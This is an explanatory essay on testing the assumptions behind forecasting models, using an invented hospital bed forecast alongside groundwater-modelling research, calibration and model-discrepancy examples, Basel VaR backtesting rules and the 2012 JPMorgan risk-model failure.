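The psychologist Gary Klein proposed the premortem, a method in which people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. According to *The Premortem*, when a decision is close but not yet final, the organisers gather people who know the subject and ask them to imagine that a year has passed and the plan was a disaster. Each person then spends five to ten minutes writing a history of that disaster. Because people write separately, the first speaker can't set the direction for everyone else.

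The hospital's managers might say, "It is March. We followed the forecast all winter, and we were badly wrong about beds. What happened?" One nurse might write that a new unit had been sending patients home the same day, and another that the hospital had filled up and surgeons had cancelled operations. The managers would add both to the register and note what staff would see if either were happening now.

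People may find it easier to criticise a plan in a premortem because nobody has to claim that it will fail. *The premortem* describes an experiment in which 178 students evaluated a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

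Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. A team that vividly imagines disaster could lose faith in a sound forecast, or spend a week on an unlikely failure because somebody described it well. The hospital should therefore use a premortem to find assumptions, and a different method to judge how likely each one is to be wrong.

A quicker exercise can help people who already blame a fault. Dhami and colleagues cite a 1984 study in which Lord, Lepper and Preston asked people to imagine how they would have reacted if a piece of evidence had pointed the other way. This made them less likely to discount evidence against their own view. The hospital's manager could ask, "If the same file had produced a forecast of 90, would I think it was full of errors?"

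### Assigned critics and real doubters

Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the group's view, whatever she thinks herself. Academic studies cited by Artner and colleagues found that this doesn't necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes makes them more confident in the explanation they already preferred. This could be because everyone knows the critic is playing a part. The group answers her objections, she stops when the exercise ends, and people feel they have tested their view.

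Someone who really disagrees is harder to dismiss, because she will keep asking until the answer satisfies her. Her doubts may also rest on something the others don't know. There is a little evidence that real disagreement helps. Dhami and colleagues describe a study of nine groups of three students, all using a shared version of ACH. Groups whose members began with similar beliefs showed stronger confirmation bias than groups whose members disagreed. Every group showed bias, however, and nine groups are too few to estimate the difference reliably.

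Managers can find real doubters by asking people to write down their views before a meeting. Suppose five people estimate the chance that every group of patients has the same average stay. If four say about 90% and one says 30%, the one who said 30% should speak first. If everyone says 90%, an assigned critic may still be better than none, provided nobody counts her losing the argument as evidence for the assumption.

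### Who should do the challenging

The person who built the model should write the first draft of the register, because she knows which simplifications she chose. She can't list the ones she made without noticing, but a colleague can add some of them. In the study of software developers cited earlier, pooling the work of four or five people doubled the number of problems found, which supports asking several colleagues instead of one.

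How much they add depends on how different they are. Suppose each of four reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing a particular missing assumption. If they notice things independently, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.76, or 76%.

If all four learned the same method from the same teacher and tend to miss the same things, the chance could be little better than 30%.

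An outside specialist may have seen the same formula fail in another hospital, and has less reason to defend it here. But specialists may also think alike. The Strategy Unit, an NHS analysis team, interviewed 11 experienced analysts about how they begin to assess a piece of quantitative work. The analysts described many of the same tests and thought that people without their training could use some of them, which is encouraging for managers who have to judge a forecast. However, specialists who rely on the same signs of quality may overlook the same errors. The interviews also can't show how often these tests find real errors.

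People who work with patients every day can notice when the model no longer matches the wards. A discharge nurse may know that most of this month's extra patients went home after a day, even if she has never seen the formula. The evidence for consulting people like her is indirect, because it comes from cases where people noticed wrong numbers, which is not quite the same as identifying a wrong assumption. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County often made good decisions when the tool's scores were too low, probably because they could draw on the call and the family's records. Carl Aslakson, who used the speed of light to survey distances, found an error in its accepted value that several physicists had missed.

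These people need questions about their own work. They might give a useful answer to "Which of this week's patients went home sooner than usual?" but will probably just nod politely if asked "Is a constant average stay a valid assumption?" Each person also sees only part of the hospital, so the nurse may not know why more people are arriving.

The staff should consider how long each conversation would take when deciding whom to ask first. The rule used earlier for ordering checks divides the chance of finding the wrong assumption by the hours needed. If half an hour with the discharge nurse has a 30% chance of exposing it, the result is 0.6 per hour. For a specialist who is certain to find it but needs 20 hours, the result is 0.05 per hour. The staff should therefore talk to the nurse first, and call the specialist if the people close to the wards can't explain the forecast.

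When someone objects to an assumption, its owner should add the objection to the register even if the group rejects it, along with the objector's name and what she expects to see if she is right. The nurse might write, "If I'm right, most of the extra patients will have gone home within a day of arriving." The group can then check her prediction against the discharge records, regardless of who argued better in the meeting.

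## Testing the conceptual model against rivals and new data

The nurse at the invented hospital has given her colleagues a specific assumption to test. How much time they should spend on it depends partly on how often a working model's assumptions turn out to be wrong. The best available figure comes from hydrogeology, the study of underground water. In *The conceptualization model problem* (2005), John Bredehoeft estimated that surprises, meaning new data that invalidate the prevailing conceptual model, occur in 20% to 30% of groundwater model analyses. A strange forecast alone does not count as a surprise, nor does one that a corrected file would explain.

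Tyler (2020), in *Are Arid Regions Always that Appropriate for Waste Disposal*, describes such a change. People had long assumed that little or no water trickled down to the water table beneath deserts. Then large-scale contamination turned up beneath desert disposal sites such as the Hanford nuclear complex in Washington State. With almost no water moving through the ground, the contamination should have stayed near the surface, so the assumption itself had to change.

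Bredehoeft's estimate is rough, and he describes the evidence for it as limited. Even in a random sample of 40 models, 10 failures would give a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 40%. The figure may be too high if people remember failures better than models that quietly worked. It may also be too low, because new data can overturn a model only if somebody collects them, and a model that nobody checks will look like a success. Voss, in *The future of hydrogeology* (2005), observes that modellers generally use all the existing data to choose and calibrate a complex model, and rarely use new data to check it. *The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (National Research Council, 1996) gives some support to the general point, listing conceptual problems and uncertain data as the most common sources of error in most uses of groundwater models.

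Nobody knows whether bed forecasts fail as often as groundwater models. When the hospital's staff decided the order of their checks, they estimated an 8% probability that a wrong assumption explained one particular wrong forecast. Bredehoeft's figure concerns whole analyses. Both figures could be right for the same hospital, because duplicate records might spoil dozens of forecasts in a year, while the assumptions fail once in the model's lifetime.

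### How calibration hides a wrong assumption

The hospital's discharge records show that the nurse was right. A new same-day unit treats 10 of the 26 patients admitted each day and sends them home after half a day. The other 16 stay five days, as patients did last year. The hospital therefore needs

(16 × 5) + (10 × 0.5) = 85 beds.

The forecast of 130 was 45 beds too high, although every patient in the file was real and the software multiplied correctly. The manager's guess of 90 was close partly by luck. Eight of the same-day patients are new to the hospital, and the other two would have gone to a ward last year. (The 85 is an average over 24 hours. The unit might hold ten patients at midday and none at midnight.)

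Suppose nobody had listened to the nurse. An analyst sees 26 admissions a day and 85 full beds, so she calibrates the model by cutting its average stay to 85 ÷ 26, or 3.27 days. The forecast now matches the number of full beds, and each week of accurate forecasts will look like more evidence for the model. But like the 3.77 days in the earlier example, the new figure is accurate only while the mix of patients stays the same.

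In January, flu brings in ten more patients a day who stay five days. The hospital needs

(26 × 5) + (10 × 0.5) = 135 beds,

but the calibrated model gives 36 × 3.27, or 118. At the earlier cost of £3,000 for each missing bed, a shortage of 17 beds costs about £51,000. If the ten extra patients had gone to the same-day unit instead, the hospital would have needed only 90 beds, and the model would still have given 118.

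Bredehoeft (2003) warns in *From Models to Performance Assessment* that a wrong or incomplete conceptual model can often be adequately calibrated. Petroleum engineers, he notes, call calibration "history matching", a more modest term. Enemark, Peeters and colleagues (2019) say in *Hydrogeological conceptual model building and testing* that the resulting parameter errors do most harm when a prediction is of a different type from the calibration data, extends further into the future, or involves different stresses on the system. A flu outbreak, for example, would be a different stress.

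*Revisiting "An Exercise in Groundwater Model Calibration and Prediction" after 30 years* (2019) describes a 1988 exercise in which graduate students calibrated a groundwater model by trial and error, then forecast the water levels in pumping wells after a change to a river. The quality of a model's forecasts was not related to how well the students had calibrated it. This is some direct evidence, but one exercise can't show how often this happens.

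### A straight line through a curved process

Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan (2014) studied the same problem in an example simple enough to solve exactly. A machine turns effort into work. In theory, the work it delivers is β × effort, where the true value of β is 0.65. In reality, friction and other losses take a growing share as the effort rises:

work = 0.65 × effort ÷ (1 + 0.05 × effort).

At an effort of 1 the machine delivers 0.62 units of work instead of 0.65, and at an effort of 4 it delivers 2.17 instead of 2.60. Suppose an analyst ignores friction and fits a straight line to measurements taken at efforts between 0.1 and 4. O’Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, reports the estimates she would get. The last column gives the distance from her estimate to the truth, divided by her own standard deviation:

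| Measurements | Estimate of β | Standard deviation | Distance from 0.65, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 3.0 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 4.7 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 6.6 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 | No limit |

More data make the analyst more certain, but her estimate settles at 0.565 instead of 0.65. *Estimating systematic errors in Bayesian inversion using transport maps* (2025) repeats the example with a different method and also concludes that extra measurements can't compensate for a wrong model.

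The analyst could notice the problem by fitting different parts of the data separately. With unlimited measurements, the estimate is 0.605 for efforts between 0.1 and 2, and 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6. The two estimates would match if she were measuring a real constant. The hospital could likewise calibrate its model separately for different days. If the same-day unit closes at weekends, patients admitted on a Sunday will stay five days on average, and those admitted on a Tuesday will have a much shorter average stay.

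The wrong value of β gives better predictions than the true one. At an effort of 6, the machine delivers 3.0 units of work. The straight line predicts 3.39 with the estimated β of 0.565, and 3.90 with the true value. O'Hagan therefore separates tuning parameters, which people adjust to make a model fit better, from physical parameters, whose true values they want to know. An average stay of 3.27 days is an acceptable tuning parameter for next week's forecast if the mix of patients stays the same. But a manager who took it as a fact about the wards would think ward patients were going home 35% sooner than last year, and might cut the number of nurses.

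### Adding a term for the model's own error

One remedy is to include the model's error in the equation. Statisticians call this error model discrepancy, meaning the difference between reality and the model's output. For the machine, the equation becomes

measurement = (β × effort) + discrepancy at that effort + measurement error.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan first modelled the discrepancy with a Gaussian process, which allows almost any smooth curve. The range of plausible values for β became much wider, and extra data no longer narrowed it around a wrong value. But the estimates still missed the true value of 0.65. Predictions were good at an effort of 1.5, within the range of the measurements, and improved with more data. At an effort of 6, outside that range, more data did not help.

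Any value of β can fit the data if it is paired with a suitable discrepancy. At an effort of 2, the machine delivers 1.18 units of work. If β is 0.65, the straight line gives 1.30 and the discrepancy must be −0.12. If β is 0.5, the line gives 1.00 and the discrepancy must be +0.18. Both combinations match the measurement exactly, and the same is possible at every other effort, so even unlimited data could not show which value of β is right.

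Knowledge about friction helped. O'Hagan included in the analysis the assumptions that nothing is lost at zero effort and that losses start gradually and grow with effort. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan report that they recovered the true parameter only with realistic assumptions like these. Predicting beyond the data requires even more knowledge, because the analyst has to know how the discrepancy behaves where nobody has measured it.

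Newer studies have found much the same. In *Bayesian model-data comparison incorporating theoretical uncertainties* (2025), researchers simulated dropping a ball from a 60-metre tower and fitted a model that ignored air resistance. Without a discrepancy term, their estimates became narrower as they added more kinds of observation, but stayed wrong. With one of the two discrepancy terms they tried, and with data on acceleration, they nearly recovered the true values. *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (2026) describes an example in which a discrepancy term widened the estimated range for gravity until it included the real value. The wider range reflects how poorly the simple model fitted the experiments.

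The invented hospital could keep its original formula and subtract 45 beds. With ten more ward patients a day, this gives (36 × 5) − 45 = 135, which is right. With ten more same-day patients instead, it also gives 135, but the hospital needs only 90. Subtracting 45 works only if the number of same-day patients stays at ten. A manager who knows that the unit has room for only ten a day can rely on the correction, but an analyst who found the 45 by comparing old forecasts with ward counts could not tell when it would fail.

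### Building rivals and finding where they disagree

A model that counts the two groups separately would be better than either repair. Before anyone had opened the discharge records, though, the staff could not have known that this was the right change. At least three models would have explained 26 admissions a day and 85 full beds:

| Model | Beds now | Home within a day | Transferred on arrival | Beds with ten more ward patients a day |
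|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups: 16 patients stay five days and 10 stay half a day | 85 | 10 | 0 | 135 |
| Shorter stays: everyone stays 3.27 days | 85 | 0 | 0 | 118 |
| Transfers: 9 go straight to another hospital and 17 stay five days | 85 | 0 | 9 | 135 |

Staff can test rival models in four steps:

1. Write down several models that rest on different assumptions, and calibrate each one until it fits the existing record.
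2. Work out what each model predicts about things nobody has looked at yet.
3. Choose an observation on which the predictions differ by much more than normal variation, and which is cheap to collect.
4. Write down which result would count against which model, and then collect the observation.

The staff can distinguish all three models in about an hour by checking the discharge records. Counting the beds again would not help, because all three models predict 85. The staff could wait for a busy month, but each extra ward patient a day adds five beds in the two-group model and 3.27 in the shorter-stay model, a difference of 1.73 beds. Ordinary variation of ten beds either way would hide this difference until there were about six extra ward patients a day. Even then, the two-group and transfer models would predict the same number of beds.

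Bredehoeft's broader advice is to collect as much data as is feasible by every applicable method, and to stay open to a dramatic change in the conceptual model. Different kinds of data can reveal something that none of the rival models predicted, such as a group of patients nobody had thought of. But a hospital has limited staff, and comparing the rival models helps them decide which data to collect first.

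The rivals also need to differ in substance. Enemark and colleagues reviewed 59 groundwater studies that considered more than one conceptual model, and identified three ways of producing alternatives. Some modellers vary the complexity, such as by dividing the same aquifer into more zones. This leaves the basic idea unquestioned, as would using a separate average stay for each day of the week in the hospital example. Others ask several teams to interpret the same data. Each team looks for the most likely model, so the results may be nearly identical.

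Enemark and colleagues prefer a method in which one team tries to make the models as different as the data allow. For example, one model might include an ancient river valley buried between the boreholes, and another might leave it out. If the models exclude each other, the team learns something about the site by ruling one out. Models can't always be made mutually exclusive, though. Water might reach an aquifer from the foot of a mountain range, through the mountain itself, or by both routes. Similarly, the hospital might both have a new group of same-day patients and be sending ward patients home sooner, so the staff should not assume that only one of their models is even partly right.

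### How often modellers test their rivals

Only 30 of the 59 studies tested their models at all. Just five considered alternatives for all three main parts of a groundwater model: the physical layout, the way properties such as permeability vary from place to place, and the processes that move water in and out. Processes received the least attention. Enemark and colleagues cite the explanation that modellers usually assume their description of the processes is complete. The hospital's programmer made a similar assumption when she left out how different patients come and go.

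The reviewers searched for studies that considered alternative models, so ordinary practice is probably worse. The same group says in *A review of conceptual model uncertainty in groundwater research* (Batelaan, Enemark and colleagues, 2022) that groundwater researchers rarely define even one hypothesis and test it with a model, although geologists have been advised for more than a century to use several.

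None of these figures shows how often a rival fails its test. According to the review, few papers reject all of their initial models. This could mean that the models were good or that the tests were too weak to reject anything. One study tested the bold idea that water was entering from a neighbouring aquifer through faults and deep cracks, but the data gave no reason to reject the models with or without this inflow.

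Enemark and colleagues describe the assessment of the Carmichael coal mine in Queensland, Australia, which could affect springs of ecological and cultural importance. The assessment used a conceptual model of the springs that predicted an acceptably small impact, although at least one untested rival also fitted the available data. The mine received approval. Enemark and colleagues see this as confirmation bias. The rival model may be wrong and the springs may be safe, but a good fit to the existing data could not justify choosing one model over the other, because both fitted.

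### Checking what the fit did not use

The table of rival models treats every stay as equal to the average. Real stays vary, so even if the shorter-stay model were correct, some patients would go home within a day. A posterior predictive check allows for this kind of variation. The "posterior" is the range of parameter values that remain plausible after fitting, with a probability for each. The analyst

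1. fits the model,
2. draws parameter values from the posterior and simulates many fake datasets with them,
3. chooses a quantity that played no part in the fitting, and
4. checks whether its real value would be unusual among the fake ones.

Suppose stays in the shorter-stay model average 3.27 days and follow an exponential distribution, in which short stays are common and a few are very long. The hospital admits 182 patients a week. If we ignore uncertainty about the average, the model predicts that about 48 of them will go home within a day, and in 95% of simulated weeks the number will be between 36 and 60. In the real records, 70 patients went home within a day, all from the same-day unit, so the model fails the check.

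The same simulated weeks would average 85 occupied beds, matching the wards, but this is no evidence for the model because the analyst chose 3.27 days to produce that match. A check on total beds would have passed a model that a check on early departures rejects. The early-departure result also depends on the assumed spread of stays, so a wrong spread can cause a failed check even if no group of patients is missing from the model. The analyst should try other reasonable spreads before she blames the average.

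Errors that remain after fitting can be informative too. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when these errors form a smooth or correlated pattern. In the machine example, a line with a slope of 0.565 is about 0.05 too low at efforts of 1 and 2, almost exact at 3, and 0.09 too high at 4. Random errors would rarely form this pattern. However, measurement noise can hide it, and O'Hagan points out that seeing the curve takes a lot of data even in this simple case.

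### Averaging the models that remain

Sometimes no affordable observation can separate the rivals. Suppose the hospital had lost its discharge records and had to plan for ten more ward patients a day. It could give each model a probability, adjust the probabilities as data came in, and use them to average the predictions. With 60% for two groups, 30% for shorter stays and 10% for transfers, the average is

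(0.6 × 135) + (0.3 × 118) + (0.1 × 135) = about 130 beds.

Under the strategy for groundwater models published by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, modellers screen the hypotheses, then calibrate the models and rank them before combining their predictions.

Averaging can reduce the harm from choosing the wrong model, but it can't correct an error that all the models share. All three of the hospital's models assume that admissions don't depend on how full the hospital is, an assumption listed in its register. If surgeons postpone operations whenever 115 beds are full, the number of full beds may never rise above 115. Any average of 118 and 135 lies between them, so no choice of probabilities could give the right answer. The managers might even become more confident because two of the models agree on 135.

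The starting probabilities are often poorly grounded. Of the 26 groundwater studies in the review that assigned them, 21 gave every model the same one. Equal probabilities would make the buried river valley as likely as its absence, even if nobody had ever found such a valley in the area. Enemark and colleagues cite a study in which using prior knowledge improved the predictions. Fit statistics may also be unreliable. Foglia, Mehl and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating model structure adequacy*, rated alternative models of a Swiss valley using three standard model-selection criteria and found that the criteria did not consistently identify the more accurate models.

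In every study that Enemark and colleagues reviewed, the starting probabilities added up to 100%, which left no room for a model that nobody had thought of. As a result, a prediction that depends on an unexamined assumption may be biased by an unknown amount, according to *Uncertainty*, part of the documentation for the model-calibration program PEST. The hospital's managers could reserve some probability, perhaps 25% based on Bredehoeft's estimate, for "none of these". They can't calculate a number of beds from an unknown model, but they would have a reason to keep some nurses on call even when the known models agree.

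### Going back to old forecasts

A post-audit compares an old forecast with what actually happened. *The conceptualization model problem* cites several for groundwater, including one of a model of Nebraska's Blue River basin, done twenty years later. Banks run a similar check on their risk models and call it backtesting. A hospital can check a bed forecast within days, so it can complete as many post-audits in one winter as a hydrogeologist might in a career.

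The size of the error is less useful than its source. Suppose that in December the hospital's calibrated model predicted 98 beds for January, based on 30 expected admissions a day. In fact there were 36 admissions a day, and patients filled 135 beds. The forecast was 37 beds too low. To find out why, the analyst puts the real number of admissions into the old model and gets 118. She can now divide the error into two parts:

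- 118 − 98 = 20 beds, because the hospital expected too few admissions.
- 135 − 118 = 17 beds, because the model was wrong even with the correct number of admissions.

Without the second calculation, the managers could blame the whole error on the flu and keep the model. The analyst can do that calculation only if somebody saved the old inputs and the version of the software that produced the forecast. She should also check the count of 135, since a fault can affect the outcome data as easily as the forecast.

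A yearly average can hide the problem. If the model were exactly right for 11 months and 17 beds too low in January, its average error would be only about 1.4 beds. The analyst should therefore group the forecasts by conditions, such as the number of ward admissions or the share of same-day patients, and look for groups with large errors. If conditions never changed while the model was in use, a perfect record is weak evidence that it would stay accurate after a change.

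A repaired model needs to be tested on data that were not used to repair it. Voss points out that when new data show that a model is wrong, modellers reformulate it until it fits, and then they can no longer check it. The hospital's staff used this month's discharge records to build the two-group model, so those records will fit it whether or not it is right. They could test it on next month's records, or set aside some of the existing records before they start and not look at them until the model is finished.

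### The dispute over validation

Passing all of these tests would not prove that the two-group model is true. Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, argue that a groundwater model is a scientific hypothesis, which people can test and refute but never prove. They illustrate this with models of an aquifer in South Dakota, salt beds in New Mexico and a valley in California, and conclude that calibration does not lead to a unique answer. They want hydrogeologists to stop using the words "validation" and "verification", which they consider misleading.

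*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) extends the argument to all numerical models of natural systems. These systems are never closed, so something outside the model can always affect them, and different models can always give the same results. The inputs are also uncertain. For example, a groundwater model may use blocks metres or kilometres across, while people usually measure the ground's properties on a much smaller scale.

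Engineers and statisticians can reply that they never meant validation as proof. The National Academies' *Model Validation and Prediction* defines it as assessing whether the real quantity is within a certain tolerance of the model's prediction, which depends on how the model will be used. A hospital booking nurses might accept errors of up to five beds. If the two-group model stayed within that limit on 28 days out of 30, the managers could reasonably use it to book nurses, even if some of its details were wrong.

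This answers the objection to the word, but part of the original problem remains. The model with an average stay of 3.27 days would pass the same test in a month when 10 of every 26 patients used the same-day unit, and would then be 17 beds too low in January. A claim of validation must therefore state the test conditions as well as the tolerance. The staff could write, "Within five beds on 28 days out of 30, with 14 to 18 ward patients and 8 to 12 same-day patients admitted each day." A manager with 26 ward patients a day could then see that nobody has tested the model in her situation.

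Rejecting a model isn't final either. Enemark and colleagues note that in Bayesian statistics new data can make a model very improbable but can never rule it out completely, and they cite advice to treat rejections as temporary. A model may also fail a test because the new data are wrong, as the South Pole station's ozone readings were. The hospital's staff should keep the shorter-stay and transfer models on file, along with the evidence against each.

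The two sides would probably give the hospital similar advice. Konikow and Bredehoeft call models valuable tools and say that testing them and studying their errors leads to better ones. Enemark and colleagues also prefer "testing", partly because "validation" encourages people to expect a positive result. The choice of word matters because someone trying to validate the bed forecast will probably compare it with last month's ward count, while someone trying to break it is more likely to ask what would happen in a flu outbreak.

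## Closing the investigation under formal rules

The staff of the invented hospital think the forecast was 130 beds because it counted same-day patients as staying five days. Before they close the investigation, someone who took no part in it should decide whether they have demonstrated this or only found a plausible explanation.

Banks have had written rules for a similar decision since the 1990s. Regulators let some of them use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses. A bank whose model understates its risk can hold less capital, so it has a reason to accept weak excuses when the model fails.

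### Counting the days when a bank lost too much

Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a set percentage of days. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is £10 million, it should lose more than £10 million on about one trading day in 100. A day when it loses more than its VaR is called an exception.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, published a test of these models in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Each quarter, the bank counts its exceptions over the last 250 trading days, or about a year. An accurate 99% model should average 2.5 exceptions, but the number in any one year depends partly on luck. If each day is independent of the others, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

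C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k),

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For no exceptions, this is 0.99^250, or 8.1%. The probabilities of one, two, three and four exceptions are 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. Together the five figures come to 89.2%, so an accurate model will have five or more exceptions about 11% of the time.

A bad model can also pass by chance. Any single cut-off that rejects most bad models also rejects many good ones, so the Basel Committee divided the results into three zones. This table shows how often three models would fall in each zone. A model with 97% coverage has exceptions on 3% of days instead of 1%.

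| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | 99% coverage (accurate) | 98% coverage | 97% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Yellow, now called amber | 5 to 9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

If profits and losses follow a bell curve, a bank with 97% coverage instead of 99% is reporting a VaR about a fifth too low.

Suppose 80 of 100 banks have accurate models and the other 20 have models with 97% coverage. In an average year, about 22 banks will be in the amber zone, and 13 of them will have a bad model. About four will be in the red zone, almost certainly all with bad models. The other three bad models will be in the green zone, where nobody checks for them.

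The test also counts only losses that exceed the reported VaR. A bank that reports a VaR far above its real risk may have no exceptions for years, so a perfect record doesn't show that its model is accurate.

### Who has to prove what

In 1996 the Basel Committee set a different burden of proof for each zone. In the green zone, the bank did not have to prove that its model was sound. In the yellow zone, regulators would normally raise the bank's capital requirement unless it could show that the model was fundamentally sound. In the red zone, regulators presumed the model was wrong and raised the requirement by a third.

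The committee allowed one excuse for a result in the red zone. If markets changed abruptly, an accurate model might have ten exceptions in quick succession. Because these would share a cause, they would be weaker evidence against the model than ten unrelated exceptions. Regulators were to accept this excuse only in extraordinary circumstances.

Banks also had to record an explanation for every exception. The Basel Committee's 1996 text sorts the possibilities into four groups:

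- The model lacks basic integrity. For example, the bank is misreporting an overseas office's positions, or the software divides by 250 when it should divide by 225.
- The model is too imprecise about some investments.
- The bank was unlucky, or markets moved in a way the model didn't anticipate. Prices may have swung more than usual, or investments that normally offset each other may have fallen together.
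- The bank's positions changed during the day, after the model had estimated the risk.

Most of the faults discussed so far would fall into the first group. The third group is the most convenient for a bank because it combines pure chance, which requires no repair, with markets behaving differently from the model's assumptions. If prices keep swinging more than the model allows, one of its assumptions is out of date. The committee accepted that this will sometimes happen to any model based on past prices, and did not think a burst of volatility necessarily called for a redesign. A reviewer should still ask the bank whether it is claiming bad luck or a changed market, because only a changed market should affect the next few weeks too.

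### The present Basel rules

The committee has since replaced the 1996 text, but the zones and their boundaries are the same. Under the current standard, *Internal models approach*, a regulator will impose a higher capital requirement for results in the amber zone. In the red zone, the regulator must raise the bank's multiplier unless it stops the bank from using the model. The multiplier rises by about the same proportion as before, 13% for five exceptions and a third for ten. The standard takes effect in a country only when that country's regulators adopt it.

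The committee's new *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* no longer includes the list of explanations or the sentence about the burden of proof. Before acting, regulators should still encourage a bank in the amber zone to present more information, and the bank must still explain every exception. This requirement could backfire if staff who don't know the cause feel obliged to write something plausible, so a reviewer should accept "unknown" as an honest entry.

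Another part of the current standard would be useful outside banking. If the day's VaR or profit figure is missing, the day counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by losing data.

Banks also run the test twice, once with their actual profits and losses and once with those they would have had by holding the previous evening's positions all day. They count the result with more exceptions. A loss that appears only in the actual figures probably came from trading during the day. The hospital's analyst separated two causes in a similar way when she put the real number of admissions into an old forecast.

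Finally, regulators test the model's simplifications directly. For each trading desk, the bank compares the daily profits its risk model can account for with the profits from fully revaluing the same positions. If the model leaves out something important, the two sets will diverge, even if no loss is large enough to be an exception. The bank ranks the days by profit in each set, and a desk can't use its own model if the correlation between the rankings is below 0.7 or if the spread of the two sets differs too much.

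### JPMorgan's new risk model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost billions of dollars on positions its Chief Investment Office had built up in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. In May the bank disclosed a loss of about $2 billion, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator. Better Markets' *JPMorgan switches risk model again after whale loss* puts the final figure at more than $6.2 billion. A US Senate subcommittee and a task force set up by the bank published reports on the losses in early 2013.

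In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit. It brought in a new VaR model rather than selling some of its positions or showing that the figure was wrong. The Senate subcommittee found that the new model lowered the calculated risk by 50% overnight, according to *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the subcommittee's report on the investment website Insider Monkey. Forensic Legibility, an unsigned website about such cases, describes hundreds of breaches of the office's risk limits and says that the new model hid some that the old one would have shown.

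The people holding the positions had proposed replacing the old model, and a lower VaR let them keep those positions. Replacing a model is the right response if it overstates risk, but a reviewer should have asked for much stronger evidence than usual that this one did.

The new model had serious faults. According to the Senate subcommittee, the man who developed it also ran it, at the request of the portfolio manager. It included untested components, and staff had to upload trading data by hand every day. IBTimes UK's *JP Morgan Earnings* reports that the head of the bank's task force blamed "sloppy implementation" and calculation mistakes for the low VaR.

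Forensic Legibility describes one of these mistakes. A formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved the model's estimate of how much prices moved. Suppose a rate rises from 100 to 110. The change is 10 and the average is 105, so the rate has moved by 9.5%. Dividing by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%. Whether the mistake was deliberate remained in dispute.

The formula may not explain the whole fall in calculated risk, even though both fell by half. A new model may differ from the old one in many ways, and some of the differences could cancel out. To find out how much the formula contributed, an analyst would correct only the formula and run the model again.

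#### How the review failed

CFO's account of the task force's findings reports that a risk committee had approved the new model. The Chief Investment Office's risk committee met infrequently, and some of the risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the office. The office's chief risk officer was new and still learning the job while the traders built up the positions. The bank's own slides, *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), describe the office's judgement, execution and escalation of problems as poor.

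Another of the bank's risk models had estimated potential losses of $6.3 billion, close to the eventual loss. Insider Monkey's summary presents this as a warning that the office failed to act on. The office had therefore accepted a surprisingly low estimate of its risk and disregarded a surprisingly high one. People in the saliva-test experiment described earlier were also quicker to accept good news. A correct forecast from one model doesn't prove that its assumptions were right, but the gap between the two models was a reason to investigate both.

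The reaction to one large loss also shows how people can keep trusting a model's assumptions despite evidence against them. According to Project Finance International's *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere*, the task force reported that Ina Drew, who ran the office, called one day's loss an eight-standard-deviation event. If losses followed a bell curve, one that large would happen about once in six trillion years of trading, so it is far more likely that they don't follow one. Even if someone had given the bell curve only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong before the loss, and such a loss would happen once in 1,000 days under the alternative, a wrong assumption would still be more than a million times as likely an explanation as bad luck.

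#### Would a backtest have caught it?

A live backtest might have taken months to expose the new model. If the old VaR was correct and losses follow a bell curve, the office's losses would exceed a VaR half that size on about 12% of days, reaching ten exceptions in about 80 trading days, or nearly four months. By then the traders could have greatly increased their positions. A test covering the whole bank might have missed the problem, because other departments' results would dilute the office's losses.

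Testing the new model on the previous year's data would have been much faster. On the same assumptions, it would have had about 31 exceptions in 250 days, three times the number needed for the red zone. Under the current Basel standard, a bank must provide a one-year backtest before regulators approve a model. The test works only if it uses the same software that the bank will use, because a careful copy without the faulty formula would have passed.

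JPMorgan later changed the model again. Better Markets reports that by 2013 the bank was using at least its fourth model for these positions since January 2012. Each change can have good reasons, but frequent changes leave reviewers only a short record for judging the current model.

### What US regulators expect of banks

When JPMorgan changed its model, detailed guidance on reviewing models was already nine months old. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7, warns that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, which fits this case well. It therefore advises banks to also seek criticism from people outside the business that uses the model. The guidance was clearly not enough here, though one case can't show whether it prevented other failures.

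On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The OCC, which regulates national banks, and the FDIC, which insures deposits, issued the same text. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), they also withdrew related guidance on credit scoring and money laundering. The main principles remain:

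- Conceptual soundness: reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and choice of data, and the evidence for them.
- Outcomes analysis: they compare its outputs with what happened.
- Ongoing monitoring: they check that it still works as products, clients and markets change.
- Effective challenge: people with enough expertise, independence and influence criticise the model and can get it changed.

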